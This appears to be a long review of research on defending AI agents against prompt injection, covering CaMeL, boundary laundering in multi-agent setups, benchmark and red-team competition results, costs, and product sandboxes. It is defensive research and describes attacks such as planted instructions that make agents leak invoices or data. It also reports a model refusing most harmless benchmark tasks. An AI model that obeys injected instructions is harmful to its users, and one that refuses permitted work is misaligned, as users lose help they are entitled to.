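Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the emailed to-do list, telling the agent to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Once the user endorses the email, the policy allows that action too. If the agent had asked about each action, the user would have seen a separate request showing the address, though after ten routine approvals they might have missed it.

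There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject many of those plans because they dislike the approach, not because they noticed an attack. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Endorsing a document is harder still, because the user has to judge the text before the agent has turned it into actions.

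A system can limit what an endorsement covers. Choudhary and colleagues use "bounded endorsement", which specifies what information the agent may take from an untrusted source and how it may use it. A user could then endorse an invoice's account number for one payment without endorsing the rest of the invoice. Garby and colleagues propose marking data that has passed through an endorsement, so that one endorsement can't set off others.

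Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA never asks a person anything during the task. It checks a hidden value against an expectation formed from trusted sources, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't make SA-CUA accept a value they chose.

They tested this on 78 tasks in which an attacker had replaced something the user needed, such as a colleague's email address. No attack succeeded. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for the undefended agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 69.2%, compared with 60.3% for the undefended agent.

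But the check needs an independent source, and a request to "follow the instructions on screen" has none. SA-CUA sends such a request back for the user to make more specific before the agent starts. The ten-item list has the same problem, because the items appear only in the email. Prudentia's single endorsement saves the most approvals on this kind of task, where the user has to decide without an independent check.

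## Whether more capable models shrink or widen the cost

Many of the losses described so far were measured on models that developers have since replaced. If better models write better plans, agents should lose less usefulness to isolation, even if the designs stay the same. But people also give better agents harder tasks, and isolation may reduce their usefulness more on those.

The first prediction is based on how hard isolation makes planning. The planner has to write instructions for data it hasn't seen, anticipate what might go wrong, and keep track of variables it can't read. GPT-4o did this badly, and FIDES lost far less usefulness from hiding data when it used OpenAI's o1 instead. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered far more than the model reading the screen, and they expect plans written in advance to work better as models get better at reasoning.

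The second prediction assumes that people will give better agents longer and harder tasks. Someone who once asked an agent to summarize a few emails may now ask it to repair a large program, where each step depends on what the last one turned up. Even a very capable agent can't plan around the contents of a file it hasn't read. Longer tasks also give restrictive labels more time to spread, as Gregory and colleagues' simulation showed.

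### Why securing each agent doesn't secure a group

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first prediction in October 2026, comparing five models with and without CaMeL. They studied groups of agents, in which an orchestrator takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialised agents. Each specialised agent treats the orchestrator as its user.

This arrangement can break CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent runs CaMeL. In one demonstration, a user asks to have a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which include a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that agent's planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads the records. But the orchestrator's program pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planner treats the whole request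 as trusted, including the planted instruction, and adds the outside email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that some request will make it possible in any such group with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents can pass results to one another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction from the data:

```python
# CaMeL on each agent: the summary becomes part of the instruction
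message_agent(f"Send Julie this summary: {summary}")

# multi-CaMeL: the summary travels separately
message_agent("Send Julie the attached summary.",
              variables={"summary": summary})
```

The receiving planner sees only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its capabilities as it moves between agents.

### Five models on the same tasks

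The first benchmark, AssetOpsBench, covers industrial equipment. One task is to identify which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. An orchestrator divides the work among four specialised agents, and a language model grades the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 tasks that were impossible because the necessary data didn't exist, leaving 112. They used no policies, so the losses come from the separation alone.

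| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% ± 5.9 | 67.0% ± 8.7 | 67.9% ± 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% ± 6.1 | 82.1% ± 7.1 | 79.5% ± 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% ± 7.2 | 64.3% ± 8.9 | 48.2% ± 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% ± 7.9 | 55.4% ± 9.2 | 50.9% ± 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% ± 8.9 | 20.5% ± 7.5 | 26.8% ± 8.2 |

Running CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for those two models.

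These averages make the trend look smoother than it is. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well undefended, but with CaMeL Fable 5 lost 21.4 points and GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4, a difference that could be chance. Fable 5 also lost more than the much older GPT-4.1, which lost 16.9, so general capability isn't the only thing that matters. Comparisons between models from the same developer support the trend better. GPT-5.5 lost less than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than half as much as Flash Lite.

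GPT-4.1 did 16.1 points worse with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL, and the margin of error on that difference is only about 13 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the 95% intervals for CaMeL and multi-CaMeL overlap for every model, but this doesn't mean the two work equally well.

Most of the failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a plan too early. A tool's result would show that the task needed another step, but the program didn't include one. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data. A better planner could include a check for this mistake, but it would have to predict the mistake beforehand.

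### Points lost and share lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues built their second benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, from AgentDojo's 97 tasks by dividing each suite's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The new version was about as hard as the original for undefended models.

| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL → CaMeL on each agent → multi-CaMeL | Points lost with multi-CaMeL | Share of performance lost |
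|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, all tasks | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% | 16.5 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5, 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1% → 84.4% → 84.4% | 6.7 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% | 20.6 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% | 53.7 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% | 49.5 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% | 20.6 | 74% |

With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 64 tasks instead of 84, and Flash Lite completed 7 instead of 27. Both lost 20 tasks, which left GPT-5.5 still useful but Flash Lite barely working.

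Whether more capable models lose more can depend on how the loss is measured. With CaMeL on each agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34.0 points and Flash Lite lost 14.4. As a share of its undefended score, though, Pro lost slightly less, 45% compared with 52% for Flash Lite. The share is usually the fairer way to compare models, because a weak model has few points to lose. Someone deciding whether to isolate a particular agent will care more about how many tasks it stops finishing.

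Fable 5 has two rows because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. The 52 must include tasks that it refused in only some configurations, since it completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed three fewer with isolation. Most of its other losses with isolation were on tasks that also had refusals, so we can't tell how many of them isolation caused.

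GPT-5.5 lost 13.4 points with ordinary CaMeL, about twice the loss that CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 with an older model. This is probably because a group needs several plans, and any of them can miss something.

### Longer and less predictable work

Both benchmarks test every model on the same tasks, so they can't show what happens when people give a better agent harder ones. The evidence that more capable models lose more usefulness when secured comes from tests with different tasks.

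In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added attacks to existing benchmarks of usefulness. AppWorld has an agent run errands across nine consumer apps, and the undefended agent made a median of 24 tool calls per task. Terminal-Bench gives the agent command-line jobs. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the CaMeL defense cut the completion rate from 82.5% to 33.7% on AppWorld and from 82.2% to zero on Terminal-Bench. With DRIFT, which can accept departures from its plan, the rates were 70.5% and 68.9%, but 22.9% of attacks on AppWorld succeeded.

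These losses are far larger than GPT-5.5's on MultiAgentDojo, and the undefended agent was about as capable on each set of tasks. But Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL with only one model, using their own adaptation of CaMeL's code. Terminal-Bench is also an extreme case because its only tool runs shell commands. The planner has to write exact commands for files it has never seen, and its next step usually depends on the output of the last command.

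*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) also reports a success rate of zero, on 232 real software bugs. Without a defense, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them. Under strict separation, the model that could edit the code received nothing from the bug report and fixed none. A more capable model would not do much better, because it would still have no information about what is broken. The result is therefore a poor guide to designs like FIDES, which let a little information through.

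Benchmarks can hide this kind of loss if their tasks never require a change of plan. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can look secure on such tasks simply by keeping to its initial plan.

Both predictions can be right at once. Suppose an isolated agent keeps 90% of its performance on routine tasks and 30% on open-ended ones. If one request in ten is open-ended, it keeps 84% overall. If half are, it keeps 60%, even though its performance on each kind of task hasn't changed. None of these studies tests several generations of models on tasks of increasing length or uses records of what people ask their agents to do, and researchers would need both to find out which effect is stronger.

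The results suggest that better models will recover some of the lost usefulness, because they will make fewer mistakes with variables and foresee more of the ordinary obstacles. They won't recover tasks that a policy forbids, or tasks where the next action depends on untrusted text that nobody has agreed to trust. For instance, o1 lost more tasks to FIDES's policies than GPT-4o did.

### What models resist on their own

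More capable models also tend to resist more attacks without isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each model without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Flash Lite's rate was also low, at 2.1%, probably because it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the average success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all involved boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too.

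On these figures, a GPT-5.5 user would give up 20 of 84 tasks to stop attacks that never worked. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the attacks' zero success rate as evidence that the model is immune, since it may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model.

Training can lower the attack success rate further without an obvious loss of usefulness. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and the training method in *RAISED* (2026) reduced that to 0.9% while preserving the model's performance on harmless tasks. *SecPO* (2026) tested a trained version of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B against attacks that adapt to their target. Training reduced those attacks' success rate from 81.3% to 8.8%.

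Adaptive attacks also succeed against newer commercial models. When Wang and colleagues let an attacking model revise each injection up to 12 times, more than 20% of attacks on AppWorld succeeded against both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the rewritten attacks in Chang and colleagues' test also succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, argue that a test should also cover many kinds of attack. They cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique, faking the structure of the conversation. They also quote an AI developer's warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

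A model's resistance to planted instructions also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 obeyed 97.0% of the simple instructions, such as deleting a file, that Hu and colleagues planted in bug reports. The user had asked the agent to act on those reports, so an instruction there looked like part of the task.

### A competition that broke every model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which human participants attacked AI agents. Gray Swan ran it with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final reply.

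Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for all the models, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and in some scenarios no attack succeeded.

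One attack template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an injection against one strong model and expect it to work on many agents.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 have done better in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

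More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Among the 13 models, those that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were successfully attacked slightly less often, but the correlation (−0.31) was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more. *INFUSE* (2026) also found an uneven pattern within one family, where attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

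Some attacks may be impossible to recognise from the text alone. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that a long task can legitimately change course when the agent learns, for instance, that somebody has approved a request. Its dataset pairs two versions of an email that differ in one clause, which asserts authority in only one of them. Two detectors did little better than chance at telling the versions apart, and one did slightly worse.

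### What isolation still buys

Isolation limits what an attacker can do, however persuasive the attack is. If the planner never reads the hostile text, an injection can't add a tool call, no matter how many versions the attacker tries. This stays true when new models or attack techniques appear, whereas developers have to keep testing a model's own resistance. This is why Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the design of agents as well as in training.

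Whether isolating an agent is worthwhile depends on what the agent can access. Suppose isolation makes an agent fail one task in five, an attack appears in one task in a thousand, and 1% of those attacks would succeed without isolation. Isolation would then be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than 20,000 times as much damage as a failed task. That seems unlikely for an agent that books restaurants but quite possible for one that runs a company's payroll. The payroll agent would probably also attract more attacks, which would lower the threshold.

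Isolation can stop a hostile page from adding an action, but the page can still contain false claims about a product or a deadline. A more capable model may help with those. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on pages designed to steer them towards bad purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5 and older models almost never chose it at low effort.

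Hu and colleagues use models' growing resistance to hijacking to loosen the isolation. In Twin Agent, one model reads the bug report but can't change anything. It sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second model, which can edit the code but never sees the report. An attack has to fit into a hint, get past a detector and hijack the second model. The design relies on Hu and colleagues' observation that the strongest recent models are hard to hijack with such a short message.

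With these hints, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the bugs, the same share as without the defense, and none of the simple attacks worked. Hu and colleagues then designed an attack for this system. It made the first model pass on a malicious hint every time they tested that step, and in 11 of 232 full runs (4.7%) the second model carried out the harmful action. When they repeated each of those 11 runs five times, the second model never carried out the action again. The design recovers the usefulness that strict separation lost, but it gives up the guarantee of security. The probability of a successful attack is low, but it has to be measured again for each new model and attack.

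## What isolation costs in tokens, time and written policies

An isolated agent usually uses more tokens and takes longer than an undefended one, even when both finish the task. Somebody also has to label its data sources and write the rules it enforces. The extra tokens and time are easier to measure than this human work, though they vary enormously between tests.

### Where the extra tokens come from

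CaMeL uses extra tokens to write a program for the whole task, to query the quarantined model, and to rewrite programs that fail.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. The medians in the paper's table give lower ratios, about 1.8 for input and 2.2 for output. The averages matter more for the total bill. They are higher, at 3.6 times the input and 6.1 times the output, because some tasks used far more tokens than the rest.

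CaMeL's token use also depends heavily on the model. In tests on AgentDojo with attacks present, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL used about 4 times the input tokens and 7 times the output tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, but 11 and 28 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because some models have to rewrite their programs more often. *ToolFence* (2026) also attributes CaMeL's slowness to repeated code generation.

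Planning in isolation can use far fewer tokens. Tool-Guard, the design in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), used about 1.45 times the tokens of an undefended agent on AgentDojo, less than half as many as Progent or DRIFT. But it is designed to stop malicious tool descriptions, so it doesn't replace CaMeL.

### Planning once or at every step

On screen tasks, the cost depends heavily on how often the planner runs. Foerster and colleagues counted tokens on 17 OSWorld tasks, with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen:

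| Agent | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total, relative to undefended | Cost of paid models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.80 million | 0.01 million | 1× | $0 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 2.95 million | 0.46 million | 1.88× | $5.40 |
| CaMeL-NOVA, page-code check | 8.44 million | 0.61 million | 4.99× | $11.57 |
| CaMeL-NOVA, both checks | 10.93 million | 0.98 million | 6.57× | $18.37 |
| Version based on FIDES | 51.72 million | 1.87 million | 29.6× | $76.07 |

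The undefended agent cost nothing only because UI-TARS ran on the researchers' own machines. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, but the paper doesn't specify how many the undefended agent had, so the multiples for a single attempt may be smaller.

Although CaMeL-NOVA's figure is only 1.88, its output rises 35-fold, because the undefended agent writes little more than its next click while the planner writes long programs full of fallbacks. Output tokens are also more expensive than input tokens, at $10 per million versus $1.25 for GPT-5 in these tests. If every token in the first two rows had been billed at these rates, CaMeL-NOVA would have cost about 3.5 times as much as the undefended agent.

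The FIDES version uses so many tokens because it resends the full history to the planner at every step. The ordinary agent also resends its history, but it stopped after 15 steps, while the FIDES version could make up to 70 function calls. If every step adds the same amount of text, an agent processes about 20 times as much text over 70 steps as over 15. On a short email task, FIDES would have far less history to resend.

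The two checks account for about 70% of the tokens in the version that uses both, but they added little security because they failed to stop branch steering reliably.

### What a multiple means in money

At the same GPT-5 prices, the average AgentDojo task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* works out as follows:

- **Undefended:** 3,764 input and 303 output tokens cost about 0.8 cents.
- **CaMeL:** 13,463 input and 1,843 output tokens cost about 3.5 cents.

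Ten thousand tasks would cost $353 instead of $77. These figures are only illustrative, because the token counts come from GPT-4o and leave out the tool descriptions, and newer models have different prices.

Someone earning $30 an hour makes the extra 2.8 cents per task in a little over three seconds. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took at least 16 seconds to answer a typical approval prompt, so isolation would cover its token cost if it saved one approval in every five tasks. The FIDES version for screens cost about $4.47 per task, which is much harder to justify.

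### Longer waits

The table shows the average time per AgentDojo task in two papers. The first two rows are from *AttriGuard*, which measured them with attacks present, and the third is from *ToolFence*.

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 s | 165.5 s | 14× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 s | 105.4 s | 7× |
| Qwen3-max | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 13× |

Both papers present competing defences, so their authors had little reason to make CaMeL fast. But *Indirect Prompt Injections* also found it slow. With GPT-4o and no attacks, CaMeL took 839 seconds on the 37 banking and Slack tasks, while an undefended agent took 511 seconds on the whole benchmark. A wait of nearly three minutes hardly matters for an overnight job, but it would make a chat assistant tedious to use.

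Some of the delay comes from making model calls one after another. An undefended model can read ten emails in a single call, while a CaMeL program may send them to the quarantined model one at a time, waiting for each answer before sending the next. Tallam and Miller estimate that ten emails could take over ten seconds this way. The calls don't depend on one another, so an interpreter could run them all at once, which would shorten the wait but not save tokens.

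Tallam and Miller suggest putting many items in one prompt instead, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts. That also saves tokens but weakens the isolation. One hostile receipt could change the amounts reported for the other 99, and the answer would carry the labels of all 100.

Their other two suggestions don't have this problem. A company can store the plans for common requests such as "summarize my inbox", since the planner wrote them without reading anything untrusted. It can also use ordinary parsers for structured data, which are faster than a model and not vulnerable to prompt injection. Tallam and Miller write that the two measures together cut tokens and delay by up to 50% in internal tests, but give no details of those tests.

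ToolFence stores decisions rather than plans. Once its judge model has approved a kind of call, such as a payment whose amount and recipient both come from the user, later calls of that kind don't need the judge. In one test, this halved the number of judge calls and cut the agent's running time from 2.4 to 1.8 times that of an undefended agent. But ToolFence lets the agent itself read untrusted text, and still relies on the judge for any call its existing rules don't cover.

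### Labelling the data

CaMeL also needs people to describe what every tool returns and decide how far to trust that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing the descriptions a modest job. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 46 AgentDojo functions that only read data and need labelling rules, and 28 that change something and need policies. AgentDojo has only four small sets of simulated accounts, while a large company may have hundreds of APIs.

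A label often has to be worked out for each item. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event. Its description is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but not if another guest did. Only the guests may read it, and the guest list differs from event to event. Somebody has to write a rule that determines both the trust label and the reader label when the agent opens the event.

They also have to choose how finely to label text, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open difficulty. Using one label per message is simple, but a message can combine text from several sources, and giving it all the same label causes label creep.

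Models can do some of this work. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and human annotators separately labelled 80 tools. Their labels agreed at 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, o1 rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, while people rated it as moderate because the tool could help with phishing. The paper recommends that people review the model's labels.

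Yan also ran a harder test, in which every label for a tool had to be correct. The model passed for 72.5% of tools. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave inconsistent answers about what five of them do. Yan concludes that such labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

Another way to reduce the work is to let an agent use tools that nobody has fully labelled. In Kravchenko and colleagues' APPA, any check that passes with incomplete labels would also pass with complete ones. A missing label can therefore block a harmless call but can't let a forbidden one through, so a company can start by labelling the tools it uses most.

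### A policy of three lines

Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one of CaMeL's policies, which checks where a new password came from. In slightly simplified form:

```python
if is_trusted(arguments["password"]):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("Password is not from the user")
```

Without this check, a hostile email could supply the new password and lock the user out of the account. Even with the check, the policy may be too loose, because it doesn't restrict when the password changes. An attacker could still trigger the change in AgentDojo's suspicious-transaction task by sending a strange payment.

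The same policy can also be too strict. If the system treats a password manager's output as untrusted, the policy blocks a user's sensible request for a password that the manager generated. Labeling the password manager as trusted would fix this, but every other policy that uses `is_trusted` would then accept its contents too, including any account numbers stored there.

Tests of *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, produced two examples of rules that were too loose. In one, the check was weaker than the written clause and let an attacker add a calendar event, which a better translator could have prevented. In the other, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy didn't forbid this, so only a better policy would have prevented it.

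Companies also have to update their policies as tools and staff change. Tallam and Miller warn that companies with hundreds of interfaces will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend writing policies in a dedicated language such as Rego, with shared modules for common rules like "share only within the company".

They also propose three levels of risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would keep the full checks and need multi-factor approval. They write that such levels preserve over 90% of legitimate workflows, but the source they cite is a general guide to access control, not a test of CaMeL. The extra confirmations would also take the user's time.

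### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension to CaMeL, can reject a plan that breaks a rule before any tool runs. It expresses the password policy in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events:

AG(update_password → password_trusted)

Here A means "on every possible run" and G means "at every point", so the rule covers every password change the program could make. Adding F, for "eventually", allows a rule that every incident ticket must at some point be resolved or escalated:

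AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

A policy that looks at one call at a time can't express this, because the violation is a call that never happens.

CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. Others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. If CaMeLoT can't determine whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted. It also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it may reject a plan because of a run that could never occur.

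Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL and CaMeLoT on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 without attacks and with plan repair almost entirely switched off. CaMeL blocked 26 tasks. CaMeLoT blocked 17 of these (about two-thirds) before they started, but it also wrongly blocked seven tasks that CaMeL completed.

With repair switched on, a false alarm would often add only one more round of planning. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that this wastes fewer tokens than abandoning a half-finished task, which seems right, but none of their experiments measures the savings.

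### Letting a model write the rules

CaMeLoT can also have a model extract rules from the user's request. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a fixed set of forms, which ordinary code turned into logic, and identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. When models wrote the logic directly, Haiku 4.5 produced entirely valid formulas for 96 tasks and GPT-4.1 nano for only 12. A valid formula uses correct notation and real tool names, but it may not capture what the user wanted.

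Mistakes in meaning are harder to spot. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model wrote policies in Rego, the language Tallam and Miller recommend. In a single attempt, it got wrong 62.5% of the policies that were meant to forbid something. Some of these compiled cleanly but contained no active rule, so they forbade nothing. The paper proposes having the model fill in a structure first, but still recommends human checking where security is critical.

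*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) suggests that the strongest models grant too much access mainly because they lack information. Fifteen models wrote permissions for 28 tools, 19 of which could supply sensitive data. Working from descriptions alone, the three frontier models granted too much access in 27 of 57 cases. When they also had the company's written policy, they made no such mistakes. Two small local models kept granting unrestricted network access even when given the policy.

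*Environment Steering* (2026) also used a model to draft its policies. The researchers corrected the policies for the first ten tasks by hand, gave the model some of these as examples, and checked the rest themselves. They acknowledge that some of the policies may be too strict or too loose.

### What cheaper models would change

Lower token prices would make planning, quarantined reading and retries cheaper, but an isolated agent would still cost several times as much as an undefended one using the same model. Better planners should narrow that gap by writing programs that work the first time, and faster models would shorten the wait.

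Prices also affect whether to use written rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a model acting as judge uses tokens at every decision, while a written rule uses no further tokens once someone has specified it. That advantage shrinks as models get cheaper, but written rules are still easier to test and audit.

Drafting labels and policies should also take less time, since a capable model can do much of it in minutes. The time spent checking the drafts will fall more slowly, because a rule that enforces nothing can look fine until someone tests it. A more capable model doesn't reduce the work of deciding what to allow, because a tool's description doesn't show whether the company wants its invoices to go to an outside accountant.

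## What shipped agent products adopted from 2024 to 2026

The best-known agent products protect their users with simpler measures than CaMeL or FIDES. The companies' own documents describe safeguards at four levels of strictness:

1. The developer trains the model to resist attacks and filters what it reads.
2. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach.
3. A restricted mode switches off risky features, or a separate model checks what the agent is about to do.
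4. The system tracks labels on data, or keeps untrusted data away from the planner.

Many products combine several levels. The table lists the main safeguards above the first level and when the company introduced or described each one.

| Product | Safeguard | Level | Date | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container for running code | 2 | By May 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Code | Sandbox for shell commands | 2 | October 2025 | No |
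| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | 2 | By May 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex | Sandbox without network access | 2 | Undated | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Container for tools | 2 | Undated | No |
| Claude Code | Automated check of commands | 3 | By May 2026 | Since August 2026, on several plans |
| Gemini in Chrome | Checking model and limits on sites | 3 | December 2025 | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | 3 | February 2026 | No |
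| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES | 4 | May 2026 | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels based on FIDES | 4 | June 2026 | No |

### Training and filters

Most agents in production rely on either a prompt that warns the model about injected instructions or a handwritten list of what is allowed, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft cites no survey and was introducing a stricter alternative, but the claim is plausible because a developer can add either measure without changing how the agent works.

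Larger companies also train their models against known attacks. Anthropic reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. The company calls these defences strong but still puts limits around the model so that a successful attack does less damage.

### Sandboxes

The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox's limits regardless of the model's output. How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on what the agent is for.

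On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container lasts only for the session and can't reach the user's own files. Anthropic writes that the possible damage is minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do".

Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, originally read files freely but asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with free network access could leak sensitive files and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox.

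Inside those limits, the agent no longer has to ask about every command. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts. This security measure made the agent more useful, at least for people who had been answering the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks failed because the sandbox blocked something they needed.

But the sandbox is still off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. It covers shell commands but not Claude's own file tools or its connectors, the programs that link an agent to outside services. It also doesn't run directly on Windows.

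Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar sandbox with the opposite default. On a user's computer, Codex by default has no network access and can change files only in the current workspace. In the cloud version, the system can use the network during setup to install the software the task needs. Before the agent starts work, the system removes any passwords and keys and, unless the user has enabled internet access, disconnects the network.

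An offline agent can't look up documentation halfway through a task. Users can give Codex network access, though OpenAI marks that setting "Elevated Risk". *Running Codex safely* describes the managed network policy for OpenAI's own developers, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This policy keeps most of the protection of working offline, but somebody has to maintain the list of destinations.

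Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work and doesn't expect the typical user to be able to judge a shell command. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork's access to each folder can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion.

This design has some drawbacks that task completion rates don't measure. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup left Cowork unusable. It then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local connectors out, partly because updates to the virtual machine broke them and partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. Companies'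 security teams complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* still lists "off" as the default for its sandbox, so users have to enable it themselves. With the standard container, tools have no network access and work in a separate folder, so the agent can't install software or reach the user's files until someone changes the settings. OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". People choose OpenClaw because it can use everything on their computer, so these limits reduce its usefulness more than they would for a coding agent that works in one folder.

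Unlike the designs in the research papers, a sandbox still lets the model read hostile text and choose every action. In the Project X task, a sandbox around shell commands wouldn't control who receives the email, because the agent would send it through a connector. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* also warns that an agent in a sandbox with network access can still leak whatever it can read.

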